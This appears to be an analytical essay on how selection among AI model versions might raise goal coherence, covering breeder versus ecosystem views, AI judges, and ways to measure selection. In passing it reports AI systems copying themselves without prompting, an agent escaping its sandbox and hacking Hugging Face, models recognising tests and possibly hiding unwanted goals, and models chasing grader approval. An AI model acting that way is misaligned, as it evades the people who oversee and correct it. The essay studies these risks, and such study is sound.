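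This kind of adaptation can be coherent. An assistant that always tries to do what the current user wants has one stable goal, even though its choices change from user to user. So does an assistant that seeks approval, as later checkpoints of o3 seemed to. In Wang and colleagues' study, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Someone who looked only at the changing choices could mistakenly conclude that any of these systems had no goal of its own, and might keep it for that reason.

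### Selection among equally capable systems

Coherence can spread as a side effect of selection for capability if it is correlated with capability. Testing whether developers also favour coherence itself would require estimating its selection gradient, which is its effect on a model's chance of shaping its successors when capability is held fixed. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate. The studies of preferences mostly compare released models from different companies, but a gradient also requires scores for the candidates that developers rejected.

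Equally capable models seem to differ in coherence, so selection could act on those differences. A correlation of −0.67 means that capability accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in circular choices. Measurement error explains some of the rest, but probably not all.

The same 0.67 correlation between capability and coherence overstates what a developer would see among its own candidates. Wang and colleagues' models range from a small Llama to GPT-5.4, whereas the finalists for one release are likely to be about equally capable. If the finalists' capability varies only a fifth as much, while models of equal capability differ in coherence as much as before, the correlation drops to about 0.18. The weaker correlation from the professional tasks drops from 0.25 to about 0.05. The one-fifth is a guess, but the results are close to the values of 0.2 and 0.05 in the earlier worked case,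 where two generations a year had little effect.

Whether more successful systems are more reliable depends on how one measures capability. Two models with the same score on short questions can still differ in reliability, so selection can favour the more reliable one. There is less room for this when the score comes from long projects, because it already includes most of that reliability.

Direct selection for consistent preferences could be zero or slightly positive, since there seems to be no public case of a developer choosing one model over another because its preferences were more consistent. Selection could well work against pursuit of a single goal in products that have to suit everyone, and favor it in agents that work alone for weeks on a fixed objective. An AI research agent that builds the next generation of models is closer to the second case.

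## Who chooses the next generation

Fifty generations can make AI systems much more coherent or much less, depending on who picks the parents. In the earlier worked case, the parents were chosen by a careful test that had a correlation of 0.2 with coherence, and fifty generations raised average coherence by 4.6 standard deviations. Suppose instead that an entertainment platform keeps the chatbots that hold people's attention longest, and these tend to be the ones that adopt new opinions for every user. If the correlation between holding attention and coherence is −0.2, fifty generations lower average coherence by 4.6 standard deviations.

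### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels propose a way to classify such cases. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and whatever spreads persists. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs survive, and parasitic programs evolved, followed by others that parasitized them.

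They think AI development is moving toward the ecosystem kind. Their main critic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes their reasons at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*:

- Anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread.
- Later selectors can undo the work of earlier ones. A developer may favour docile models, but a platform may then favour versions that get past content filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacks.
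- Farmers breed for traits like milk, which don't help a cow escape. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, and people's advantage in cognitive ability is what keeps them in control.
- Any containment that works less than perfectly favours the systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting and had exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. They don't call this evolution yet, but they think it makes an ecosystem possible.

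In an ecosystem, people lose the ability to set the direction of selection, and selection wouldn't necessarily favour coherence. A computer virus spreads without any preferences, and a small, fast copier might outnumber an agent that plans for months. But an agent that had to earn money for its own computing would lose a lot by acting inconsistently, especially if other agents could exploit it.

### Domesticated AI

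Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, had earlier disputed Hendrycks's prediction that selection will make AI selfish. They apply biologists' usual test for domestication, whether people control reproduction. By that test AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Selection by people can produce the opposite of selfishness, as it has in many dogs, because owners kill aggressive animals or stop them from breeding. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

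In July 2026, Boudry published a condensed version of his essay in PNAS as a reply to *Evolvable AI*. He argues that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, often without meaning to. He thinks such variety in tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type. He counts even the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, because people set the benchmarks that its agents have to pass.

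This argument works well for selfishness, which few customers want, but less well for coherence. Varied tastes prevent convergence on a trait only if they differ on that trait. If half of all breeders selected for coherence and the other half selected equally strongly against it, the average would stay the same while the two groups of systems moved apart. But almost everyone who pays for an agent wants it to finish its projects. If coherence helps with that, thousands of independent breeders will all select for it.

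Human control doesn't rule out side effects either. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People who keep their favourite animals change the breed without planning to. If coherence rose without anyone choosing it, that would also be unconscious selection, and it could happen even in a fully domesticated population. Holsteins, for example, became less fertile even though dairy farmers had almost complete control over their reproduction.

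### More rounds than people can review

Boudry expects developers to notice bad traits and select against them. He points out that AI companies already retrain models that behave deceptively. Müller and colleagues doubt this will be enough. They argue that as systems get more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

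In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But they had years between generations to notice problems. The AIDE² system retained new versions of its research agent at a rate of about 320 a year. If a fault took two weeks to appear, the system would already have built about twelve more generations on top of it.

At that pace the system would also try about 4,500 candidates a year. Suppose a careful review takes one person a day, and a person does 225 reviews a year. Reviewing every candidate would take twenty people, but reviewing only the ones the system keeps would take one or two. A company could easily afford that for a single loop, and the 140 or so reviewers needed for a hundred loops would be expensive but possible. Time is the harder constraint, because the system kept a new version every 27 hours on average. A one-day review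 would barely fit between generations, and a two-week trial wouldn't fit at all.

The alternative is to let the loop run and check later. If developers find a fault, they can, unlike farmers, restore a version saved before it appeared. But they would lose the improvements made since then, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to keep the newer version and patch it.

More rounds of testing can even help people find rare faults. Suppose an agent fails badly in one task out of 10,000, and each generation takes a 300-task test. A single test will miss the fault 97 percent of the time, but if fifty generations inherit the fault, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of them fails a test. This helps only if someone treats that failure as evidence about the whole lineage. The fault will survive if the loop just discards the agent that failed and keeps a sibling with the same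 fault.

Boudry's other reassurance is that selfish drives would take many generations to evolve. He says thousands in one essay and millions in the other, but derives neither figure. A thousand generations would take three years at AIDE²'s pace and a week with ten-minute rounds, so the number of generations will provide less protection as rounds get shorter. Boudry's stronger point is that selection would have to be blind throughout those generations, with nobody weeding out the selfish systems. Coherence might need far fewer generations, since a dozen made a clear difference in the worked case.

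A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* objects that the line between domesticated and feral has already blurred, citing an incident in which an OpenAI agent system broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. Such an escape shows that containment can fail, but evolution would also require the escaped system to leave lasting copies that differ from one another and spread at different rates.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to check for such a loop. They list five properties: a system can create new instances, pass on things like prompts and code, vary them, face selection, and act on the outside world. A Darwin Gödel Machine in a locked sandbox has the first four, so the list is better at detecting evolution than at showing who directs it. Their proposed limits address control more directly, because they would keep reproduction under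 human control by forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves unsupervised.

The two sides are closer on policy than on forecasts. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that he and his co-authors want absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry wouldn't go that far, but he supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

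### Buyers who switch every few weeks

Customers also choose among models, some of them very often. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to hundreds of AI models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, and that most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic kept halving every six weeks, it would have about 0.25% of its original traffic after a year.

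Most companies probably don't switch this fast. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a working application in the past year. Of those, 70 percent said the swap had taken at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13 percent said it had taken almost no effort. These results are compatible with Vercel's figures, which come from a service that makes switching easy. Vercel measures traffic, so a few heavy users can dominate its figures, while the survey gives each respondent equal weight.

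Even very fast switching can leave the next generation unchanged. Suppose company A's model scores 60 for coherence, company B's scores 50, and each has half the traffic. The average request then goes to a model with a score of 55. Buyers come to prefer A's model and give it 80 percent of the traffic, which raises that average to 58. Each company now builds one successor from its own model. If the successors resemble their parents perfectly, they'll score 60 and 50, exactly as before. The buyers have changed which model people use, but not which models developers build from. (The Price equation counts a model's successors, and it had one however many customers it had.)

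Buyers do affect successors if B runs out of money and closes, or if B copies A's recipe. They can also affect them by complaining. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's latest flagship and quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising to prioritise making upcoming models nicer to work with. If OpenAI does this by redesigning the next model, customers will have changed what that model inherits without any selection between candidates.

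Fast switching also leaves buyers little time to learn how coherent a model is. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, was among the gateway's top models by volume two weeks after its release. Nobody could have tried it on a month-long project by then. Some buyers may move to whatever is newest, and their choices would then favour only novelty.

Open-weight models give buyers a more direct way to shape successors, because anyone can download one, train it further and publish the result. These models handled 11 percent of the gateway's tokens in April, 29 percent in June and 56 percent in August, although Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, puts their share of August spending at only 14 percent. This partly supports the worry that control is becoming less centralised. But using an open model doesn't create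 a successor, and the figures don't show how many of these users train models of their own.

### AI systems as judges

As agents produce more candidates than people can grade, developers have a reason to let AI systems grade them. Boudry and Friederich argue that if advanced AI directed its own evolution, selection would still not be blind, because the AI would choose with foresight. That seems right, but the breeder would then be a machine, and the direction of selection would depend on how it judges candidates.

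An automatic judge can compare far more candidates than a human can. Choosing the best of 1,000 instead of the best of 10 roughly doubles the selection intensity, from 1.54 to 3.24. But if the automatic score is less than half as informative about coherence as the human judgement it replaces, selection for coherence gets weaker, while selection for whatever the score does reward gets stronger.

Automatic scores can miss large differences. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports how Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but the human graders put Fable 17 points ahead. A developer using only the index would have little basis for choosing between two such candidates.

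Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a warning about using models as judges, but it doesn't show how they would choose successors. The comparison was with human work, not other models' work, and the models could have preferred their own output because its phrasing was familiar, whether or not it was coherent.

Suppose a judge favours candidates as coherent as itself. Each generation has three candidates, one scoring 5 points below its parent for coherence, one the same, and one 5 points above. The first parent scores 50, and successors inherit coherence perfectly.

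| Judge | Coherence of the candidate kept in generations 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Keeps the most coherent candidate | 55, 60, 65, 70 |
| Scores 60, keeps the candidate most like itself | 55, 60, 60, 60 |
| Scores 50, keeps the candidate most like itself | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Scores 40, keeps the candidate most like itself | 45, 40, 40, 40 |

A judge that favours models like itself moves candidates toward its own level of coherence, after which further generations change nothing. Replacing the judge with each new winner doesn't help, because the winner already matches the old judge. A developer would often use its best current model to judge that model's descendants, so the row of 50s seems the most likely result of this kind of favouritism. In that case, faster research would leave coherence at its current level.

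Favouritism toward a family of models would also block improvements from outside. If a judge adds 10 points to the scores of its relatives, it will pass over an outsider that is 9 points better. With fewer outsiders, later rounds have less variation to select from. *The sterile society* describes a similar narrowing in online culture, where systems that promote popular posts use the results of one round as the material for the next.

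AI judges could also strengthen selection for coherence. If a judge has circular preferences, its final choice can depend on the order it sees the candidates in. A more coherent judge would avoid this and grade more consistently. If the judge's criterion favours coherent candidates, and the winners become the next judges, each generation will choose its successors more accurately than the last. Of the ways AI could choose the next generation, this one comes closest to the claim that a weak force becomes strong by itself. It requires judges that reward coherence, or something closely tied to it, rather than mere resemblance.

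AI judges might end up rewarding flattery. GPT-6.2 Astra strikes Mowshowitz as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Over generations, models selected by such judges could become very consistent in seeking high ratings while getting worse at everything the judges don't check.

### Breeding against unwanted coherence

A developer may want an agent that sticks to a project through setbacks but not one that carries on after the user cancels it. Both behaviors are kinds of coherence, and a developer that can measure them separately can select for the first and against the second.

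Breeders do this with an *index*, a score that combines several traits. In the worked case, the developer picked the best of ten candidates on capability alone. Suppose that unwanted persistence has a correlation of 0.2 with capability. Each round then favours it by 0.31 standard deviations, although nobody wants it. The developer can subtract a multiple of each candidate's persistence score from its capability score, with both in standard deviations:

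| Multiple subtracted | Selection on unwanted persistence | Selection on capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.51 |
| 0.4 | −0.31 | 1.42 |
| 1 | −0.97 | 0.97 |

Stopping the rise reduces selection on capability by only 2 percent, and fully reversing it reduces that selection by 8 percent. A company in a race could probably accept either reduction. Extra generations multiply the effect, as for any other trait. With a multiple of 0.4 and the same heritability as before, persistence falls as fast as coherence rose in the worked case.

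Stopping the rise in persistence takes away so little of the selection on capability because the correlation is weak. If the correlation were 0.8, the company would have to give up 40 percent of that selection, which it might not accept. The result also depends on how well the test measures persistence. If the test score has a correlation of only 0.5 with the real trait, subtracting 0.4 times the score merely keeps persistence level.

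The test can also get worse with use. A candidate can pass because it stops whenever the user cancels a project, or because it stops only in situations that resemble the test. Selection favours both kinds of candidate equally, and more rounds will spread whichever kind is more common among the capable candidates. Müller and colleagues describe this problem with antibiotics, and it can arise in a breeding programme too. A developer can reduce it by changing the test situations every round, so that a candidate that has only learned to recognise the old ones fails.

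Engineers can remove an unwanted trait through redesign as well as selection. Boudry's example of companies retraining deceptive models is mostly redesign, which can work in one generation if the engineers know what causes the trait. If they don't, selecting against it may be the best they can do, and fifty rounds of selection a year would then be better than two.

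## Warning signs and how to measure them

A developer can select against unwanted coherence only if it notices that coherence is changing and knows why. No company seems to have published such records for coherence, but one that saves its discarded versions would have most of what it needs. Seven signs are worth watching:

| Sign | Measurement | Worrying result | Innocent explanation | Who holds the data |
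|---|---|---|---|---|
| More generations a year | For each clock, the number of rounds in which candidates differed in coherence and the winners passed it on | Several times as many as a year earlier | Many releases from one base, or many rounds among near-identical candidates | Developers; outsiders see only releases |
| Choices made without a person | Share of keep-or-drop decisions that software made alone | A large share on every clock, including flagships | Software makes the trivial choices and people make the big ones | Developers |
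| Kept versions are more coherent | Mean coherence of the kept versions minus the mean of all candidates | Above zero on average over many rounds | Luck | Developers that save what they discard |
| Successors resemble their parents | Parent-successor slope among one developer's candidates | Well above zero, even after a change of base model | Parent and successor learned from the same data | Developers |
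| Coherence outruns capability | Coherence compared with what the older models' trend predicts | New models are repeatedly above the trend | The capability test has topped out | Anyone, for released models |
| Coherence rises where nobody trained for it | Coherence on subjects and tasks that training didn't target | A steady rise over many generations | Training on other tasks carried over | Developers, who know what they trained on |
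| Less variety between lineages | Spread of coherence scores across lineages | The spread shrinks while the average rises | Shared data, or companies copying each other | Anyone, for released models |

According to the breeder's equation, selection should raise coherence each year by the number of generations times the selection differential times the parent-successor slope. With 12 generations a year, a differential of 2 points and a slope of 0.3, coherence should rise by about 7 points a year. If it rose by 20, most of the rise had another cause. If any of the three factors is zero, selection should cause no rise, however large the other two are.

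The share of decisions made without a person should be measured separately for each clock. If software sorts 4,500 agent variants a year and people choose two flagship models, software has made 99.96 percent of the decisions even though people made the two that matter most. Counting human sign-offs can also understate automation, because the person may approve whatever the AI recommends. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose surveying staff whenever a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run. The survey would include whether people adopted an AI's recommendation "without significant modification". They warn that staff may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations.

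Surveys can be weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. A log of how often people overrule the AI's recommendation would probably be more reliable than a survey.

Coherence can also seem to grow faster than capability because the capability test can no longer register improvement. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, so a better model couldn't have scored higher on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. It helps to use several measures of capability, as Wang and colleagues did when they repeated their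 analysis of coherence and capability with six other capability indices.

Low variety is hard to interpret because models from different companies are already alike in some ways. Wang and colleagues studied 20 models from ten providers and found a median correlation of about 0.79 between two models' preferences among types of question. When the models could write about anything, 336 of the 400 essays were "contemplative". Companies mostly don't build their models from each other's weights, so shared data and similar training seem more likely causes than selection. The similarity also depended on the setting. Given tools and free time, Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 tended to read astronomy news. Models with similar preferences may also differ in coherence, so a developer has to track similarity and coherence separately.

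### Forty checkpoints, four of them kept

Suppose that a developer branches a training run several times and saves 40 checkpoints. It keeps four to continue from. Before it deletes the rest, all 40 take a coding test and a coherence test. The coding scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and the coherence scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the two is 0.4. These numbers are invented, as are the scores of the four kept checkpoints:

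| Kept checkpoint | Coding | Coherence | Coherence predicted from coding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 64 | 58 | +6 |
| B | 72 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| C | 70 | 63 | 55 | +8 |
| D | 74 | 56 | 57 | −1 |
| **Average** | **73** | **60** | **56.5** | **+3.5** |

The selection differential for coherence is 60 − 50, or 10 points.

Four checkpoints picked at random wouldn't average exactly 50 either. The standard deviation of their average is

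10/√4 × √(36/39) ≈ 4.8

where the second factor allows for the fact that nobody can pick the same checkpoint twice. The observed 10 points is about 2.1 times this, and a random choice would do that well only about 2 percent of the time. (A developer with all 40 scores can skip the formula. It can have a computer pick four at random 10,000 times and count how often they average 60 or more.)

The next step is to remove the part due to capability. A straight line fitted to all 40 checkpoints has a slope of 0.4 × 10/8, or 0.5, so each extra point on the coding test predicts half a point of coherence. The kept checkpoints are 13 points above average in coding, which predicts 6.5 points of extra coherence. That leaves 3.5 points, and if the developer had ignored coherence and chosen only on coding, luck would produce a remainder at least that large nearly one time in five. (The regression for selection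 gradients splits the 10 points slightly differently, into 5.8 and 4.2, because it allows for some of the extra coding skill having come along with coherence.)

There is fairly good evidence that this round favoured coherence, but little evidence that the developer favoured it for anything beyond coding skill. The 6.5 points still count as selection for coherence. They are the side effect the original argument predicts, and successors can inherit them just as well as the other 3.5.

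If the remainder stayed at 3.5 points, the developer would need about six rounds like this one to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. That would take a month with a round every five days, but three years with two flagship generations a year, and no company could afford 40 flagship candidates per round. Selection is therefore easiest to measure when rounds are frequent, which is also when it is likely to be fastest.

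The calculation could be wrong for two reasons. The first is that checkpoints from the same branch tend to be alike. If the 40 came from eight branches of five checkpoints each, and all four winners came from the same branch, the developer effectively made one choice out of eight. Even if that branch is the most coherent, a random choice would pick it one time in eight, which is much weaker evidence than a 2 percent chance would be.

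Developers also rarely choose on a single score. If the team also watched the candidates work on longer projects, the extra 3.5 points might reflect capability that the coding test missed. Adding the project results to the regression would help, if the team recorded them.

### Selection or deliberate training

Suppose the developer continues training from the four kept checkpoints, and the next 40 checkpoints average 63 for coherence. The parents averaged 60, so perfect inheritance would only have brought the successors to 60. The further training must have added at least 3 points.

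If the successors average 57, the cause is unclear. Selection could explain the whole rise from 50 if successors keep seven-tenths of their parents' advantage. But they could also have inherited none of that advantage, with the new training data adding all 7 points.

An unselected line would show how much of the rise came from selection, as the University of Minnesota's unselected herd did for Holsteins. The developer would pick four of the 40 checkpoints at random and continue from them with the same data, code and compute. If their successors also average 57, the choice of parents contributed nothing. If they average 50, selection produced the whole rise. The random four should average about 50, or the developer has to adjust for the difference. This test doubles the cost of the round, which a company might accept for scaffolds and short branches, but surely not for flagships.

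There are cheaper clues:

- *Timing.* Deliberate training should raise coherence when engineers change the recipe. Selection should raise it round by round while the recipe stays the same, and stop if the developer starts choosing at random.
- *Branching.* A rise along a single run with no branches can't come from selection between generations.
- *Pattern.* Training that rewards consistent answers about medicine should help most with questions about medicine. Selection on long projects should help most with whatever makes agents finish them.

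A rise in coherence that nobody trained for is one of the weaker signs of selection, because training on one task often changes behaviour on others. Wang and colleagues found several preferences with no obvious source in training, such as an aversion to real estate work, but they couldn't test whether these came from pretraining or from something later because they had no access to the models' pretrained versions. An untrained rise is a good reason to run an unselected line for comparison, but without that comparison it is weak evidence of selection.

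### Results that would count against the hypothesis

A single round with no selection differential would be weak evidence against selection, because chance alone moves the average of four checkpoints by about 5 points. Over fifty rounds, the standard deviation of the average differential would fall to about 0.7 points. The earlier worked case, which picked the best of ten candidates on a weakly informative score, implies a differential of 3.1 points on this scale. If the fifty rounds averaged zero, that would be strong evidence against selection of that strength for that clock and that kind of test.

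A differential near zero among agents that developers chose for finishing long projects would be the most damaging result, because those conditions should favour coherence most. If coherence doesn't help there, the premise that selection favours it is probably wrong.

A parent-successor slope near zero, meaning that more coherent models don't tend to have more coherent successors, would count just as strongly against the claim that selection is raising coherence. This would hold even if the versions kept were always more coherent than those discarded. The claim would be equally weakened if coherence rose as fast in an unselected line as in the selected one.

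A developer could also test directly whether the number of generations matters by running two lines of agents for the same time, with the same total training and equally good tests, but putting one through 12 rounds of selection and the other through 48. If the argument is right, the line with 48 rounds should gain about four times as much from selection, less whatever it loses as variation runs out. If both lines gain the same amount, the argument is wrong that shorter generations strengthen selection.

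If the hypothesis is wrong, it is most likely only partly wrong. Coherence might build up across checkpoints and scaffolds while a base model is in use, then return to the same level with each new flagship. Selection would then be strong over months but weak over several years. A developer could check this by comparing new flagships whose predecessors ended up with very different levels of coherence.

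If coherence stagnated, that would refute the prediction that it will rise. Selection for coherence could still be strong, because rebuilding models can cancel its gains.

### What outsiders can see

Developers don't usually release the versions they discard, so outsiders can't calculate a selection differential from released models alone, however many they test. In the checkpoint example, an outsider who could test only the four survivors would measure an average of 60 but could not know that the full set averaged 50.

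Outsiders have recently learned more about pretraining, the slowest cycle in model development. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published the trend in its pretraining *loss*, which measures how well a raw pretrained model compresses text (lower is better). OpenAI had published its own in November, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Five releases post-trained from one base therefore share a single pretraining loss. If companies marked every pretrained model on such a curve with its date, outsiders could count flagship generations directly. The curve would not measure coherence, and it would reveal selection only if the companies included the models they abandoned.

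Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, wants evidence that would help governments and the public track how far AI is building AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, from 30 November, says AI systems in some projects propose and test their own ideas, "though people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue". Judging which results to pursue is close to choosing the parents of the next generation, so this sentence is a useful public baseline for the share of decisions made without a person. AISI adds that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation shapes the next more.

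Chan and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, has the most detailed list of things to report. Several of its 14 metrics bear on the signs in the table:

| Metric | What it could show about selection | Difficulty and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI systems are choosing which models to build on | Fairly hard to collect, and very sensitive |
| AI permission lists | Which choices an AI may make without human approval | Among the easiest places for companies to start |
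| Researchers' time | Whether people still spend time reviewing what AI produces | Moderate effort, with privacy problems |
| Compute efficiency | Whether training runs could get shorter | Moderate to easy, and not very sensitive |
| Misalignment evaluations | Whether models have goals that developers don't want | Easy, since many companies already run them |

None of the 14 metrics counts generations or compares kept versions with discarded ones. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. A selection differential would suit such a system because a company could report the number of candidates, the number kept and the difference in average coherence without revealing how it trained any of them.

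METR, an outside organization, saw much more than the public has when it assessed research speed at Anthropic. According to METR's own description, which Mowshowitz quotes, it saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also learned when unreleased models became available to most of the company's staff, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful dates in the assessment. This date is better than a release date for counting generations because a model can start to shape its successor from that day.

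Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't have settled every question.

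Publication would still have let others check METR's reading, which is useful because readings differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Even this unusual access wouldn't have been enough to measure selection for coherence, which would require testing the discarded versions, or asking the company to test them, before they are gone. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

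### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements depend on models behaving in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. A model that suspects it is being tested may answer more consistently than usual, for instance because it notices that one question is a rewording of another.

Recent models often recognise tests, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their own study's limits. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models are getting better at this and change their behaviour when they recognise a test. A test may therefore contain few examples of how a model acts when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

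Coherence scores could show a false trend if newer models suspect more often that they are being tested. Suppose that suspicion adds 30 points to a model's score. If an older model suspects a test 20 percent of the time and a newer one 90 percent of the time, the newer one will score 21 points higher on average, even if the two are equally coherent in ordinary use.

The selection differential is safer in one respect, because it compares candidates with each other. If all 40 checkpoints are equally likely to suspect a test, suspicion raises every score by about the same amount and the differential stays at 10 points. But the capable models that developers keep may also be better at recognising tests. If the kept checkpoints suspect a test 90 percent of the time and the average candidate 60 percent of the time, that difference alone contributes 9 of the 10 points. Successors may also inherit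 the suspicion, and the parent-successor slope would then partly measure that inheritance.

Tests can also underestimate coherence, because a model that steadily pursued a goal its developer wouldn't like might hide that goal while being tested. The most worrying kind of coherence could therefore be the hardest to detect. Chan and colleagues warn that misalignment evaluations may underestimate the problem for this reason.

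Wang and colleagues think their experiments are less vulnerable than most because each model had to start on the work it chose, and few of the choices had an obviously right answer. This makes it harder for a model to give the answer it thinks the testers want, but the model could still try to be consistent, which is a safe strategy in almost any test.

A better check is to compare test scores with records of ordinary work. An agent that manages purchases for a year will face nearly the same choice dozens of times, worded differently, and its decisions show how stable its preferences are. If the agent is much more coherent in tests than in those records, the tests overstate its coherence.

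However, only the kept versions have such records, because discarded versions never go into use. To compare the two groups fairly, a developer would have to give a random sample of discarded versions some ordinary supervised work before deleting them.
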